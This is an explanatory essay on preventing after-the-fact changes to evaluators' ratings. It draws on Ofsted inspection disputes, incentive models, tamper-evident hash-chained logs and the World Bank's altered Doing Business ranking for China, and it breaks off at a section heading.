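# Preventing changes to evaluators' ratings after the fact

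## How a rating can change after the evaluator has given it

Inspectors rate hospitals and restaurants, analysts rate bonds, and testers rate AI systems. People act on these ratings without repeating the work, and they assume that the published rating is the one the evaluator reached. It usually is, but after an evaluator settles on a rating, others handle it before it is published, and some of them are senior people with a stake in the outcome.

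In a school inspection in England, the *evaluators* are a team of inspectors from Ofsted, the national inspectorate of schools and children's services, who normally visit the school for two days. They examine the evidence and reach a result, which is the *rating*. Until September 2024 the rating included one overall grade for the school, from Outstanding down to Inadequate; inspectors now grade each area of the school's work and give no overall grade. The *evidence base* is the notes, data and survey answers on which the rating rests. Under Ofsted's *School inspection operating guide for inspectors* (2025), inspectors must also record how they weighed the evidence, in more detail where a decision is complex or could have greater consequences.

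The *sponsor* of an evaluation is anyone who commissions, pays for or hosts it, or stands to gain or lose by it, so one inspection can have several sponsors. Parliament funds Ofsted, which also collects fees from some of the providers it inspects, according to Ofsted's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26*. The school is also a sponsor, because it hosts the inspectors and has much to gain or lose from the grade. In *All Saints Academy, Dunstable, R (on the application of) v The Office*, the High Court judge Cavanagh (2024) listed what a school graded Inadequate could lose: pupils, teachers, its local reputation and, for an academy (a state school outside local-authority control), possibly the government agreement under which it operates.

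### Five routes

Suppose a team has settled on a low grade and somebody powerful would prefer a higher one. Five routes lead there.

The crudest way to change a rating is to edit the data behind it. If a grade depends on attendance figures, raising those figures raises the grade without anyone having to overrule an inspector. World Bank staff, for example, changed country data behind the bank's Doing Business rankings. Editing the data leaves the scoring method and the evaluators' reasoning unchanged, so the change is hard to spot in the finished report.

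A rating can also change because someone changes the scoring rule or the threshold between grades. Under the Ofsted handbook of July 2022, a single Inadequate key judgment, or ineffective safeguarding, made the whole school Inadequate. Waiving that rule a week after an inspection would lift a school out of that grade without anyone disputing a finding. The problem arises when a change applies to inspections already done. Overall grades for schools ended only for inspections from September 2024 onwards, and each new edition of Ofsted's guidance has a start date.

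A senior person can also pressure the evaluator into changing the rating. The records then look in order because the evaluator enters the new rating under their own name. They may look the same when an evaluator changes a rating for good reasons after a colleague challenges it.

Someone who cannot change a grade can still change what readers learn by deleting text from the report. If a school's report keeps its grade but loses the paragraph on muddled safeguarding records, parents get a different picture of the school. Withholding a report or removing it from a website prevents embarrassment because outsiders cannot read the rating, even though it remains as the evaluator left it.

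### Moderation, override and alteration

Many of these changes are legitimate, such as correcting typing errors in data, adjusting badly set thresholds, or removing a paragraph that could identify a child. Taking down a report can also be right. Schools Week's *Ofsted removes school's 'inadequate' rating after internal review* describes how Ofsted removed a published Inadequate report on Queen Emma Primary School in Cambridge. Ofsted had already rejected the school's complaint, but an internal review then found that it had not looked hard enough at concerns about one of the grades. Any sponsor with a bad report would ask for such a removal, and the school had started a legal challenge. But Ofsted announced the removal, gave its reason, and promised a new inspection instead of simply giving the school a better grade.

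*Moderation* is the review of a draft rating by a second qualified person before it becomes final. Ofsted moderates the worst results most heavily. When inspectors provisionally place a school in a "category of concern", the legal label for schools with serious failings, a hub of experienced inspectors reviews all the evidence. Under Ofsted's *Inspection information for state-funded schools* (2026), the hub can confirm the decision, recommend different grades or ask for more evidence. A recommended change goes to the regional director, who may accept it or refer it to the national director. The national director decides, sometimes after consulting a panel of senior leaders that includes the Chief Inspector.

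An *override* is a recorded decision by an authorised person to depart from the evaluator's rating, which stays on file. A director at the top of Ofsted's hierarchy would be overriding the inspectors if they rejected the inspectors' grade but left it on record with the reasons for rejecting it. Overrides can be mistaken or self-serving, but anyone with access to the file can see that one took place and ask why.

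An *alteration* replaces or removes the evaluator's rating or evidence so that nobody can see the original. The new rating may be the one an override would have produced, and it may even be more accurate. A director who types Good over Requires Improvement has altered the rating even if they sincerely believe the school is Good.

### All Saints Academy v Ofsted

A rating can be reconsidered even in a functioning system, as happened at All Saints Academy, a secondary school in Dunstable. Four Ofsted inspectors visited in November 2022 and told the school's leaders the grades at the end, warning that these were provisional. A more experienced colleague read the lead inspector's draft report and questioned whether the overall grade fitted the commentary and whether the evidence was consistent. A senior inspector then also had concerns. Ofsted re-examined all the evidence and concluded that it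 did not support the grades, mainly because the grades did not match what pupils, parents and staff had said in surveys.

On 20 January 2023 Ofsted told the head that the inspection was incomplete and that inspectors would return. Four different inspectors came on 24 January. They added their own evidence to the first team's, which they kept because Ofsted doubted that team's judgments but not its notes. Almost all their grades were lower than the first team's.

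| Area | First team, provisional | Second team, final |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of education | Good | Requires Improvement |
| Behaviour and attitudes | Requires Improvement | Inadequate |
| Personal development | Good | Requires Improvement |
| Leadership and management | Good | Inadequate |
| Sixth form | Good | Good |
| Safeguarding | Effective | Not effective |
| Overall | Requires Improvement | Inadequate |

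After two rounds of checks, a senior inspector who had been on neither visit moderated the second draft. The school sent back about 21 pages of objections, and Ofsted adjusted some wording but no grade. The school then lodged a formal complaint, which included an allegation of bias against the regional office. A senior inspector from another region upheld one part of it, and Ofsted amended three passages so that the safeguarding findings reflected the evidence more exactly. The final safeguarding section no longer called the staff who make safeguarding decisions "insufficiently trained". That wording was removed after the evaluators had finished, and a sentence about gaps in leaders' information replaced it. A milder criticism of staff training stayed in the list of things to improve, which suggests that nobody was trying to hide the problem.

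The school applied for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was the best one. Another judge, Linden, allowed two of the school's ten grounds to go to a full hearing. The eight he refused included an allegation that the first team had wanted to award Good overall and that somebody had dissuaded them. They also included a complaint that the final report named all eight inspectors at the end but gave the views of only the four who came second.

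Ofsted had some justification for naming the first four inspectors, since they had collected part of the evidence behind the final report. But most readers assume that a person named under a rating agrees with it. Linden refused permission, so neither allegation reached a full hearing. Cavanagh did not decide a related dispute over whether the first lead inspector had told the head that he favoured a rating of Good.

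On 18 July 2024 Cavanagh dismissed both surviving grounds. The school first argued that Ofsted had given it too little explanation to contest the draft. Cavanagh found that the draft set out the criticisms, that the inspectors had explained them in person, and that the school's detailed reply was perhaps the clearest proof that it understood them. The school also argued that the final report gave too few reasons, including for the change in judgment between the two visits. Cavanagh held that Ofsted had no legal duty to explain the change, because the first team's provisional views had "fallen away" and comparing the two sets of grades would have confused readers to no benefit. He had also declined to order Ofsted to hand over the first team's draft report, which the school had never received, because it was irrelevant to the grounds before him.

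Cavanagh's ruling is narrow. He said he had not decided which team was right about the school. *Ofsted wins High Court battle with school over 'inadequate' report* (Cumiskey, 2024) reports the school's response that it had tried to establish how two teams using the same framework had reached seemingly different conclusions. That is a fair question, which the litigation did not settle.

### How often ordinary correction happens

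Two-visit inspections are rare. The best figures on ordinary corrections come from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which rates hospitals, care homes and general practices in England and lets each provider check the draft report for factual errors before publication. In June 2024 CQC reported 140 accuracy challenges from 684 published assessments, about one in five. After the provider had seen the draft, CQC changed the overall rating in 7 of the 684 assessments (about 1%) and the score for a category of evidence in 29 (about 4%). Even if all seven changes in overall rating followed a challenge, 95% of challenges left the overall rating unchanged.

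Complaints to Ofsted show a similar pattern. In 2025–26, across everything it inspects, Ofsted closed 1,240 complaints and upheld 26% at least in part. It changed the overall judgment in 19 cases and declared 18 inspections incomplete. Schools Week's *Missed inspection targets and 5 more findings from Ofsted's annual report* reports that, for schools alone in 2024–25, Ofsted closed 410 complaints, upheld 110 at least in part, and changed two overall judgments.

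An inspectorate that changed a tenth of its overall ratings after showing drafts to the people it had rated would need to explain why. A rate near 1% looks like routine correction, but it could also mean that an organisation is slow to admit mistakes. Queen Emma's first complaint, for example, failed before the review found a fault. The CQC figures also do not separate upgrades from downgrades, and they count only changes made after the provider has received the draft. A count like that would miss the fall at All Saints from Requires Improvement to Inadequate, because Ofsted had discarded the first team's grades before it sent the school any draft.

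### Telling a correction from an alteration

Organisations can use three main controls to protect ratings. An *audit trail* records who changed what, when and why, and keeps the earlier value. Its strictest form is an *append-only log*, where people can add entries but nobody can change or remove one unnoticed. A *named evaluator* is the person whom the record or published report identifies as standing behind the rating. *Separation* means keeping the evaluators' pay, appointment, reporting line and data out of the sponsor's control.

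Ofsted has parts of each of these safeguards. Its reports name the inspectors. The September 2026 edition of its *School inspection operating guide for inspectors* assigns moderation of the worst provisional results to "different" inspectors, a word missing from the 2025 edition. A central hub now investigates complaints independently of the region concerned. Inspectors type their notes into Ofsted's system and, under its rules, keep no copies. This is sensible for children's privacy, but an inspector who came to suspect tampering would have nothing of their own to compare with the official file. Detecting tampering would therefore depend heavily on how well the file records changes made to it.

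To judge a change to a rating, it helps most to know who made it, whether they recorded a reason, whether the old rating survives, and whether the people affected were told. At All Saints, reviewers and then a second team made the changes, which went against the school, the party with most to lose. The school did accuse the regional office of bias, and the regional director picked the second team. Ofsted wrote down its reason before the second visit. Its files still contain the old grades and notes of the meeting at which the first team announced them, but it never sent out the first draft report.

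The school learned of the change by telephone and letter. Parents did not get the same explanation, and Cavanagh saw no reason why they should. They could read in the final report that the school's leadership was Inadequate, but not that four of the inspectors named at the end had provisionally rated it Good two months before the second visit.

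## What audit trails, named evaluators and separation can and cannot stop, in theory

The reviewers who marked All Saints Academy down had no obvious reason to want a worse grade. Economic theory mostly deals instead with cases in which somebody would gain from a better rating and can offer something to the person who decides it.

### Side deals between evaluators and the people they evaluate

The best-known model comes from the economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper that a journal published in 1986. In the model, an owner hires an agent to do the work and a supervisor to watch him. The agent's output depends on his effort and on how easy conditions happen to be, and the owner sees only the output. The supervisor sometimes learns how easy conditions were. When she does, she can prove it to the owner or pretend that she found nothing, but she cannot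 forge evidence.

If conditions are easy and the owner does not know it, the agent can work less, blame a hard year and collect the same pay. If this is worth £10,000 to him, he will offer the supervisor up to £10,000 to keep quiet, and a supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by accepting. He could also offer a good reference or a future job. To keep her honest, the owner must promise her at least £10,000 for reporting that conditions were easy. Preventing the bribe therefore costs the owner money even if nobody ever strikes a deal. Tirole concluded that the threat of such deals can make supervisors try less hard and people in an organisation share less information with each other.

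With ratings, the evaluator is the supervisor and the school or company being evaluated is the agent. Ratings differ from Tirole's model in two ways. Tirole's supervisor can hide evidence but not invent it, whereas an evaluator can shade a grade up or down without forging anything, because a grade is partly a matter of judgment. Tirole's owner also wants the truth, whereas a sponsor who commissions an evaluation may want a high rating and can simply ask for one, so nobody needs to bribe the evaluator. Readers such as parents and investors do want the truth, but they usually have no contract with the evaluator and no way to reward her.

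The person being evaluated can also pay the evaluator beforehand not to look, which leaves no finding for anyone to alter. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to include such deals. They found that the owner can ignore this possibility if supervision is cheap and likely to find something, presumably because the reward for reporting a finding then gives the supervisor enough reason to look. Evaluations that take months and often find nothing are more vulnerable to these deals.

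### When it pays to alter a rating

In both models the evaluator agrees to the deal. A senior person with access to the file may not need her agreement. Altering the rating pays if

*G* > *p* × *F* + *C*

where *G* is what the person gains from the new rating, *p* is the chance of exposure, *F* is the penalty after exposure (a lost job, a fine, a ruined reputation) and *C* is the cost of making the change, including the trouble of getting into the file and of keeping colleagues quiet.

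Suppose a director would gain £100,000 from a better rating but lose £400,000 if the change to the rating were discovered. The figures below are invented and are in thousands of pounds.

| Arrangement | *G* | *p* | *F* | *C* | *p* × *F* + *C* | Does altering pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 100 | 5% | 400 | 5 | 25 | Yes |
| Audit trail | 100 | 30% | 400 | 5 | 125 | No |
| Audit trail that hardly anyone reads | 100 | 3% | 400 | 5 | 17 | Yes |
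| Named evaluator | 100 | 15% | 400 | 30 | 90 | Yes, barely |
| Audit trail and named evaluator | 100 | 40% | 400 | 30 | 190 | No |
| Separation | 20 | 5% | 400 | 5 | 25 | No |

An audit trail mainly raises *p*. Naming the evaluator raises *p* a little, because she has a reason to object if a rating she never gave appears under her name. It also raises *C*, because the director must now win her over or keep the report from her. Separation lowers *G*, because the person who can reach the file no longer has much to gain. It can also raise *C*, because a sponsor who wants a change must first influence someone in another organisation.

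The audit trail that hardly anyone reads does worse than no controls because *p* is the product of three chances: that somebody can see the change, that somebody looks, and that the person who looks can do something about it. Suppose these are 12.5%, 50% and 80% without a log, which makes *p* 5%. A log that raises the first chance to 75% raises *p* to 30%. But if people then assume that the log is enough, and the chance that anyone looks falls to 5%, *p* drops to 3%, which is lower than without the log.

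The size of the stake matters more than any of these controls. If the rating is worth £1 million to the director, he will not be stopped by an expected cost of £125,000, or even by certain exposure, which costs £405,000. Only a heavier penalty or a smaller gain will stop him, and none of the controls sets the penalty. If the board responsible for punishing the director also wanted the better rating, *F* may be close to zero however good the records are.

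The condition also assumes that people weigh the benefit of changing a rating against the risk of exposure. A director who sincerely believes the evaluators were wrong does not think he risks exposure. Deterrence does little in his case, but an audit trail still helps because it preserves the original rating for others to compare with his.

### Chaining the records

An ordinary audit trail is a database table, so an administrator can edit it. One remedy is *segregation of duties*, a rule that no single person can enter, approve and unlock the same record, but this fails if those people answer to the same boss.

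*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes a different remedy, based on cryptography, and starts from the example of the laboratory notebook. The notebook's pages are numbered and sewn in, and scientists fill them in order without leaving blanks, so a later insertion leaves marks. But someone can change a digital file without leaving any sign on the disk.

Their solution uses a *cryptographic hash function*, which turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length, the document's *hash*. Computing a hash is easy, but finding two different documents with the same hash is infeasible. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters, and changing a single letter of the document gives a completely different hash.

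To chain a list of records, the log-keeper feeds each record into the function together with the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored with record i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Suppose an inspectorate logs four ratings and a director later changes School B's rating from Requires Improvement to Good. The hashes in this table are made up and cut to four characters.

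| Entry | Original record | Stored hash | Record after the edit | Hash that a checker now computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | School A: Good | 7f3a | School A: Good | 7f3a |
| 2 | School B: Requires Improvement | c41e | School B: Good | 58d0 |
| 3 | School C: Good | 09bd | School C: Good | b7a9 |
| 4 | School D: Inadequate | e652 | School D: Inadequate | 1c34 |

A checker who starts at the top gets the right hash for School A. For School B the result is 58d0 instead of c41e, because the record has changed. School C's record is unchanged, but its hash depends on School B's, so it is wrong too, and so is School D's. If the director overwrites c41e with 58d0 to hide the change, the first mismatch moves to School C.

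Someone who alters an entry in a hash-chained log can hide the change by recomputing every hash from that entry to the end. This takes a computer a fraction of a second, and the log then looks intact. Haber and Stornetta saw this gap in their own scheme, in which a time-stamping company issued linked certificates to its customers. A suspicious person could ask the next customer in line for their certificate, then the one after that. The company could then cheat only by preparing a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

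### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

Somebody outside the organisation therefore has to hold the latest hash. If a newspaper, a regulator or the evaluator herself has recorded e652, they can detect the director's rewrite because his log ends in 1c34. The outsider needs only those characters and learns nothing about the ratings from them.

*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposed printing a daily hash in newspaper advertisements, which would end up on library microfilm in so many places that tampering would be very hard. The paper also described a company that chains its own accounting records and sends the final value for each period to an outside service, which is close to what an inspectorate would need. The company Surety has run such a chain since 1995 and prints its current hash in the *New York Times*, according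 to *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020).

Several services that distrust one another can link their tamper-evident records instead of relying on a single trusted outsider, as *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) describes. Rival rating agencies could do the same, since each has a strong incentive to catch the others changing ratings.

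Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central service, which uses the document's hash to choose witnesses at random from a list of participants. If a tenth of the participants are corrupt and the scheme chooses ten witnesses, a forger must try about ten billion documents to find one whose witnesses are all corrupt. If 90% are corrupt, using 500 witnesses would still raise the number of tries to nearly 10²³. The drawback is that the chosen witnesses must be reachable and answer promptly.

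A hash can reveal only changes made after it is lodged, whoever holds it. If an inspectorate lodges its hash every Friday, a director can rewrite Monday's rating on Thursday and nobody outside will have anything to compare it with. Haber and Stornetta suggested lodging a log at the end of each business day. For ratings, even a day may be too long, because a sponsor often learns the provisional result at the closing meeting.

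Hashing something as short as a grade can also reveal the grade. An outsider who knows that the record must read "School B:" followed by one of four grades can hash all four possible records and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the record, and keeping that number in the file, prevents this.

A hash could help Ofsted's inspectors detect tampering, since they are not allowed to keep copies of their notes. If an inspector took home a hash of the evidence file, she would hold no child's data and could not reconstruct the notes from it. If she later suspected tampering, anyone with access to the file could hash it again and compare the result with hers.

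### Proving one entry among a million

A plain hash chain is slow to check. To show that entry 500,000 in a log of a million is the original, a checker must work through the half million entries after it. A *Merkle tree*, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle introduced in 1979, arranges the hashes so that the same check takes about 20 steps.

The four ratings above would make a small tree. The log-keeper hashes each rating to get A, B, C and D. She hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. She then hashes AB and CD together to get the top hash, which she lodges outside. To convince School B that its rating is in the log, she gives the school only the hashes A and CD, so it never sees another school's grade. The school hashes its own rating to get B, hashes A and B together to get AB, hashes AB and CD together, and checks that the result equals the lodged top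 hash.

Cox (2019) explains in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* that proving one record is in a tree-structured log of N records takes log₂ N hashes. A million records need 20, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, compared a hash chain with their tree on 80 million events. The chain might need an 800-megabyte trace to prove that one event was in the log, while the tree needed 3 kilobytes. Their prototype logged 1,750 events a second on a single processor core. Inspectorates produce ratings far more slowly than that, so processing load is no reason for one not to use a tamper-evident log.

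Auditors also need to know that today's log still contains everything in last month's. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental internet specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example with a seven-entry log. When the log had four entries, its top hash was k. The top hash is now the hash of k and l, where l covers the three new entries. An auditor who kept k needs only l from the log-keeper. If hashing k and l together gives the new top hash, the first four entries haven't changed. For a million entries, this kind of proof takes at most 21 hashes.

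Crosby and Wallach designed their log for a keeper whom nobody trusts, which is the right assumption if the keeper works for the sponsor. The keeper must be able to prove at any time that a given entry is still there and that the current log extends an earlier one. A dishonest keeper can still try to run two logs, showing one to the sponsor's friends and the other to the regulator. The people who receive top hashes can detect this by comparing them. Laurie and colleagues leave the method of comparison outside their specification and conclude that users must for now treat each log as a trusted third party. Cox is more optimistic because each user's software refuses any new log that does not extend the one it saw before. A keeper who has deceived one user must therefore show that user the false version forever, and will be exposed if it ever fails to do so.

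Logs that nobody can erase can conflict with privacy rules, which may require an organisation to delete a child's or patient's details after some years. Crosby and Wallach's design lets the log's keeper delete agreed kinds of entries and prove that it removed nothing else.

Hash functions can also become insecure over time. SHA-1 was sound in 1995, but by 2017 researchers could produce two documents with the same SHA-1 hash. Bayer and colleagues showed how to renew an old time-stamp by stamping the document and its certificate together under a newer function before the old one is broken. Their paper corrected the 1991 scheme, which renewed only the certificate, so a forger who could break the old function could substitute a different document afterwards.

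### What the records leave out

A chained log preserves a coerced rating as well as an honest one. If a director pressures the evaluator into giving a rating of Good before she enters anything, the log will record Good under her name with a valid hash.

Logging ratings early can help. Haber and Stornetta coined the term "tamper-unpredictable" for documents that nobody has a reason to change until long after their creation. Their example is a company that produces many documents a day, a few of which later turn out to be incriminating. If the company routinely time-stamps all of them, it can't secretly change the incriminating ones once it learns which they are. Evaluators could log their evidence on the day they collect it and their provisional rating before the sponsor hears of it. If the rating then changed under pressure, the log would show both versions, and somebody could ask why it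 changed.

This works only if the first entry is candid. An evaluator who knows that every provisional grade is permanent may discuss it with her manager first and log only what they agree, and she may write vaguer notes. A strict log can thus move the argument about a rating off the record, and it does not record the deal to stop looking that Bac and Kucuksenel modelled. Crosby and Wallach state explicitly that a log cannot stop a client from entering garbage. Their guarantee covers an event only once someone has entered it correctly.

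Entries can also be missing, a problem that Certificate Transparency handles well for website certificates. A web browser trusts a site because a certification authority, an organisation that checks who controls a web address, has signed a certificate for it. Hackers who broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011 used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates, and the attack prompted engineers to build public logs of certificates. Most people's browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed receipts from at least two logs, so authorities have a reason not to skip them.

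Readers of ratings could likewise refuse any rating without a receipt, which would stop them from accepting a forged rating of Good. This would not stop a sponsor from suppressing a rating of Inadequate, because the sponsor isn't asking anyone to accept it. To make suppression detectable, the log needs an entry when the evaluation starts, stating what the evaluators will examine and when they expect to finish. Readers can then see when an evaluation has started but has no matching result.

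Finally, somebody has to read the log. Under Crosby and Wallach's definition, a log is not tamper-evident for an entry if the log-keeper knows that nobody will check that entry. They also had to assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

A log can easily go unread. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes twelve certificates that the Croatian authority Fina issued, without permission, for the address of a service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Fina issued them between February 2024 and August 2025, and all of them went into the public logs. Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, from outsiders, and its staff misjudged the first two reports they received.

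Cloudflare is about as well placed to read these logs as any company could be, since it runs logs itself and sells a service that monitors them. It said it had failed three times. Its alerts did not cover numerical addresses, its filters were too weak for the volume of entries, and it had not switched on the alerts for all its own domains because they were so noisy. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. The log worked in that the entries were still there for a stranger to find after 18 months. But a rating usually influences a decision within weeks, so a parent who learned 18 months later that a director had rewritten a grade would already have chosen the school.

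### Naming the evaluator

Naming an evaluator can help her resist pressure to change a rating, because she has more to lose if the change is exposed. Suppose a sponsor threatens to withdraw a contract worth £30,000 to her unless she raises a rating, and there is a 30% chance that the truth will come out. If the report is anonymous, exposure might cost her £50,000, an expected loss of £15,000, so she gives in. If the report names her, exposure might cost her £150,000 in reputation and legal liability, an expected loss of £45,000, so she refuses. Naming her also lets readers question her and lets her say in public that a rating is not hers.

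This assumes that the people whose opinion of her matters want accurate ratings. An evaluator who lives on commissions also needs a good reputation with the sponsors who might hire her next. If naming lets sponsors identify harsh graders and she loses a further £25,000 of future work, refusing now costs her £55,000 and she gives in after all. So naming should work better for salaried inspectors than for freelancers chosen by the organisations they evaluate.

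Retaliation is the other main objection to naming evaluators. An angry sponsor who knows an evaluator's name can sue her, complain about her or try to have her removed, and the public may abuse her as well. How much publication adds to this risk depends on the kind of evaluation. The head of All Saints had met the inspectors, so the school learned nothing new when their names were printed, though parents and reporters did. In a desk review, the sponsor deals only with an office, so anonymity does protect the evaluator. A compromise is to record the name in the file and give it to a regulator but not to the public. The evaluator is then still accountable to someone and harder for the sponsor to single out, but she loses the public reputation that helped her refuse to change a rating.

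Liability gives evaluators reason to hedge their language and to choose whichever grade is easiest to defend in court, and it may lead good candidates to turn the work down. A named evaluator may also resist legitimate corrections during moderation, because changing her mind can look like giving in.

Naming an evaluator stops changes to a rating only if the evaluator sees the final version and can refuse to sign it. At All Saints, readers would have learned more if the first four inspectors could have recorded their view in the final report or taken their names off it.

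Digital signatures make the refusal effective. A digital signature is a mark on a document that only the signer can produce and anyone can check. If only the evaluator holds her signing key, a director who changes her rating from Requires Improvement to Good cannot sign the changed rating in her name. He would have to issue it unsigned or under his own name, so he could override her rating but not alter it silently.

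### Separating evaluators from sponsors

Separation removes the threat itself, because the sponsor can no longer withdraw the £30,000 contract. In Tirole's terms, it leaves the two sides fewer ways to reward each other. Rotating evaluators has a similar effect, because people trade favours more easily when they expect to meet again next year.

The main argument against separation is that outsiders know less. Suppose an inside evaluator has an 80% chance of finding a serious fault and an outsider has a 40% chance. If the insider reports 60% of what she finds and the outsider reports 95%, readers will hear of the fault 48% of the time with the insider and 38% with the outsider. Separation then makes the ratings more honest but less informative. If pressure cuts the insider's reporting to 40%, readers will hear of the fault only 32% of the time with her, and the outsider does better. With these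 invented numbers, the outsider does better whenever the insider reports less than 47.5% of her findings. People who disagree about separation often agree that pressure exists but disagree about how often it succeeds or how much outsiders miss. Both are hard to measure, though field experiments described in a later section have tested parts of each.

An outside evaluator with full access to staff, files and systems might find nearly as much as an insider. But the sponsor usually grants that access and can withdraw it, so it can threaten an outsider's access instead of her pay. This is a particular difficulty with AI systems, because the developer holds most of the evidence. A legal right of entry, such as inspectorates commonly have, removes much of the threat.

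Separation can also shift tampering from the ratings to the data behind them. A sponsor who can no longer pressure the evaluator can still edit the data before she receives it, and an outside evaluator is less likely to notice an odd figure. Separating evaluators while letting managers prepare the evidence unchecked may therefore make alterations harder to find. Logging raw data at collection, before anyone knows which figures will matter, protects against this better than independence does.

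Too little contact between providers and evaluators also causes errors. The CQC changed some scores after showing providers its drafts, and a rule that kept providers and evaluators apart until publication would have left those scores unchanged. Separation does not have to go that far. A provider can send written objections to an evaluator whose pay and appointment it does not control, and an audit trail can store each objection with the reply.

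Separating evaluators from those they rate doesn't make them independent of whoever pays and appoints them. A government inspectorate is separate from the schools it inspects but not from ministers, who may have promised that schools are improving. If every company in an industry must pay a fee and a regulator assigns the evaluators, no single company can do them much harm by complaining about a bad rating. The evaluators still depend on the industry as a whole, though, which could lobby for a lower fee or a friendlier regulator.

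## The World Bank's Doing Business rankings

The World Bank, which lends money and sells advice to governments, also ranked them for most of two decades in its annual Doing Business report. The report scored 190 countries on how easy their rules made it to run a private company, from registering it to closing it. Governments used good ranks to attract foreign investors, and the index steered billions of dollars of the Bank's lending, according to the Center for Global Development's *Data Manipulation Scandal Could Topple Heads of World Bank and IMF*.

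In 2017 and 2019, Bank staff changed data that the Doing Business team had already settled, because someone senior wanted a different result. The Bank's internal auditors examined the controls and reported their findings in *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (World Bank, 2020). The law firm WilmerHale investigated who had done what. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), the firm's report, drew on more than three dozen interviews and 80,000 documents selected from about five million.

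### An in-house ranking

About 60 staff and consultants compiled Doing Business inside the World Bank's Development Economics department (DEC). These evaluators therefore worked for one of their sponsors, the Bank's management. The countries they ranked were also sponsors, and some were large shareholders in the Bank. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the Bank's separate Independent Evaluation Group, studied how people used the rankings.

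Each edition used about 490,000 data points. The team sent questionnaires to experts in every country, and analysts turned the answers into scores. The topic's leader, a reviewer from another topic and a data manager then checked each score. After meetings with DEC's managers, the team sent the tables to the whole Bank for comment, in what was called the Bank-wide review. The team could still change data between this review and publication, because colleagues often spotted real errors. All the disputed data changes happened in that period.

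### China in the 2018 report

Each report was dated the year after it was published, so the 2018 report came out in October 2017. China had ranked 78th in the 2017 report. From May 2017, Chinese officials complained to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and to other senior people that this rank did not reflect their reforms. Kim replied that the method might need updating but that they should also keep reforming, which he said he told every country that complained. Machen and colleagues did not suggest that the officials had behaved improperly.

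Disappointing China would have been awkward at the time because the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and China was nervous about how the Bank would recalculate ownership shares. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, told the investigators that the Bank was in "very deep trouble" if the capital campaign missed its goals.

On 11 October DEC's senior director sent Kim's office the final rankings, with China down seven places at 85. He explained that China had improved, but the countries around it had improved more. By 16 October an aide to Kim had complained that China was not "coming out OK." That day a leader of the Doing Business team approved the report with China at 85 and released it to the printer. Over the next three days senior staff considered several ways to improve China's ranking.

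| Date (October 2017) | Option | China's rank | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | The team's own data | 85 | Approved for printing |
| 17–18 | Add Hong Kong's data to China's | 70 | Simulated, then rejected by Georgieva |
| 18 | Add Macao's data as well | Unknown | The team had no data for Macao |
| 18–19 | Use the better of Beijing and Shanghai, not an average | No gain | Simulated, then dropped |
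| 19 | Change three of China's data points | 78 | Published on 31 October |

The idea of adding Hong Kong's data to China's came out of a meeting in the president's suite on 17 October. The team's leaders said that China's data were accurate and that the Bank should publish them unchanged, but Kim's aides told them to simulate the addition anyway. Hong Kong ranked 5th separately, and adding it would have made China the only country with data from three cities. By the next day DEC's senior director had approved the change and the team was ready to send a revised report to the printer, but an aide told them to wait.

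That afternoon Georgieva called a meeting and said that she was now overseeing the matter. She ruled out Hong Kong for political reasons. A member of the team's leadership then suggested scoring countries on the better of their two cities, and she asked for a simulation. The idea failed because it would have raised other countries near China in the rankings too. Paul Romer, who had been responsible for the previous edition as the Bank's chief economist but took no part in these events, wonders in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* whether the staff had expected this and were quietly resisting. A scoring rule applies to every country, so changing it is a clumsier way to help one country than changing that country's data.

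On 19 October DEC's senior director advised Georgieva to go back to "Plan A", which was to publish the real numbers with a long explanation of China's progress. Later that day the team's leadership learned that Georgieva had asked Simeon Djankov to steer the report to publication. Djankov, an economist, had helped found Doing Business and was now advising her.

He and a small group of team leaders looked for data points that were open to reasonable question and that they could change with the least damage elsewhere. They chose one each for starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. The credit data point concerned a Chinese law on loans backed by collateral, which the team had at first refused to give full marks. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, so a higher mark was defensible, and no other country had the same law, so the change would not affect other countries' scores.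 The leaders unlocked the tables and made the three changes. Djankov called it "excellent work" and told them to publish.

China's score rose from 64.5 to 65.3, according to figures in Lokmat Times. Scores in the middle of the table were so close that this 0.8-point increase moved China up seven places, back to its old rank.

DEC's senior director wrote to Georgieva on 20 October that he could "live with" the solution. He told the investigators that she thanked him in her office for doing his "bit for multilateralism". The weekend before publication, she went to a Doing Business manager's home to collect a printed copy of the report, and thanked the manager for helping to resolve the problem with China.

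The people involved chose the rank first and looked for evidence afterwards, so the three changes were not corrections, although each could pass for one on its own. Readers of the report saw only the rank of 78, so this was an alteration by the definition used here. In an April 2020 results brief, the World Bank (2020) used the altered rank when it credited its technical assistance with helping China climb almost 50 places, from 78th to 31st. From the team's original figure, the climb would have been 54 places.

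### Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 report

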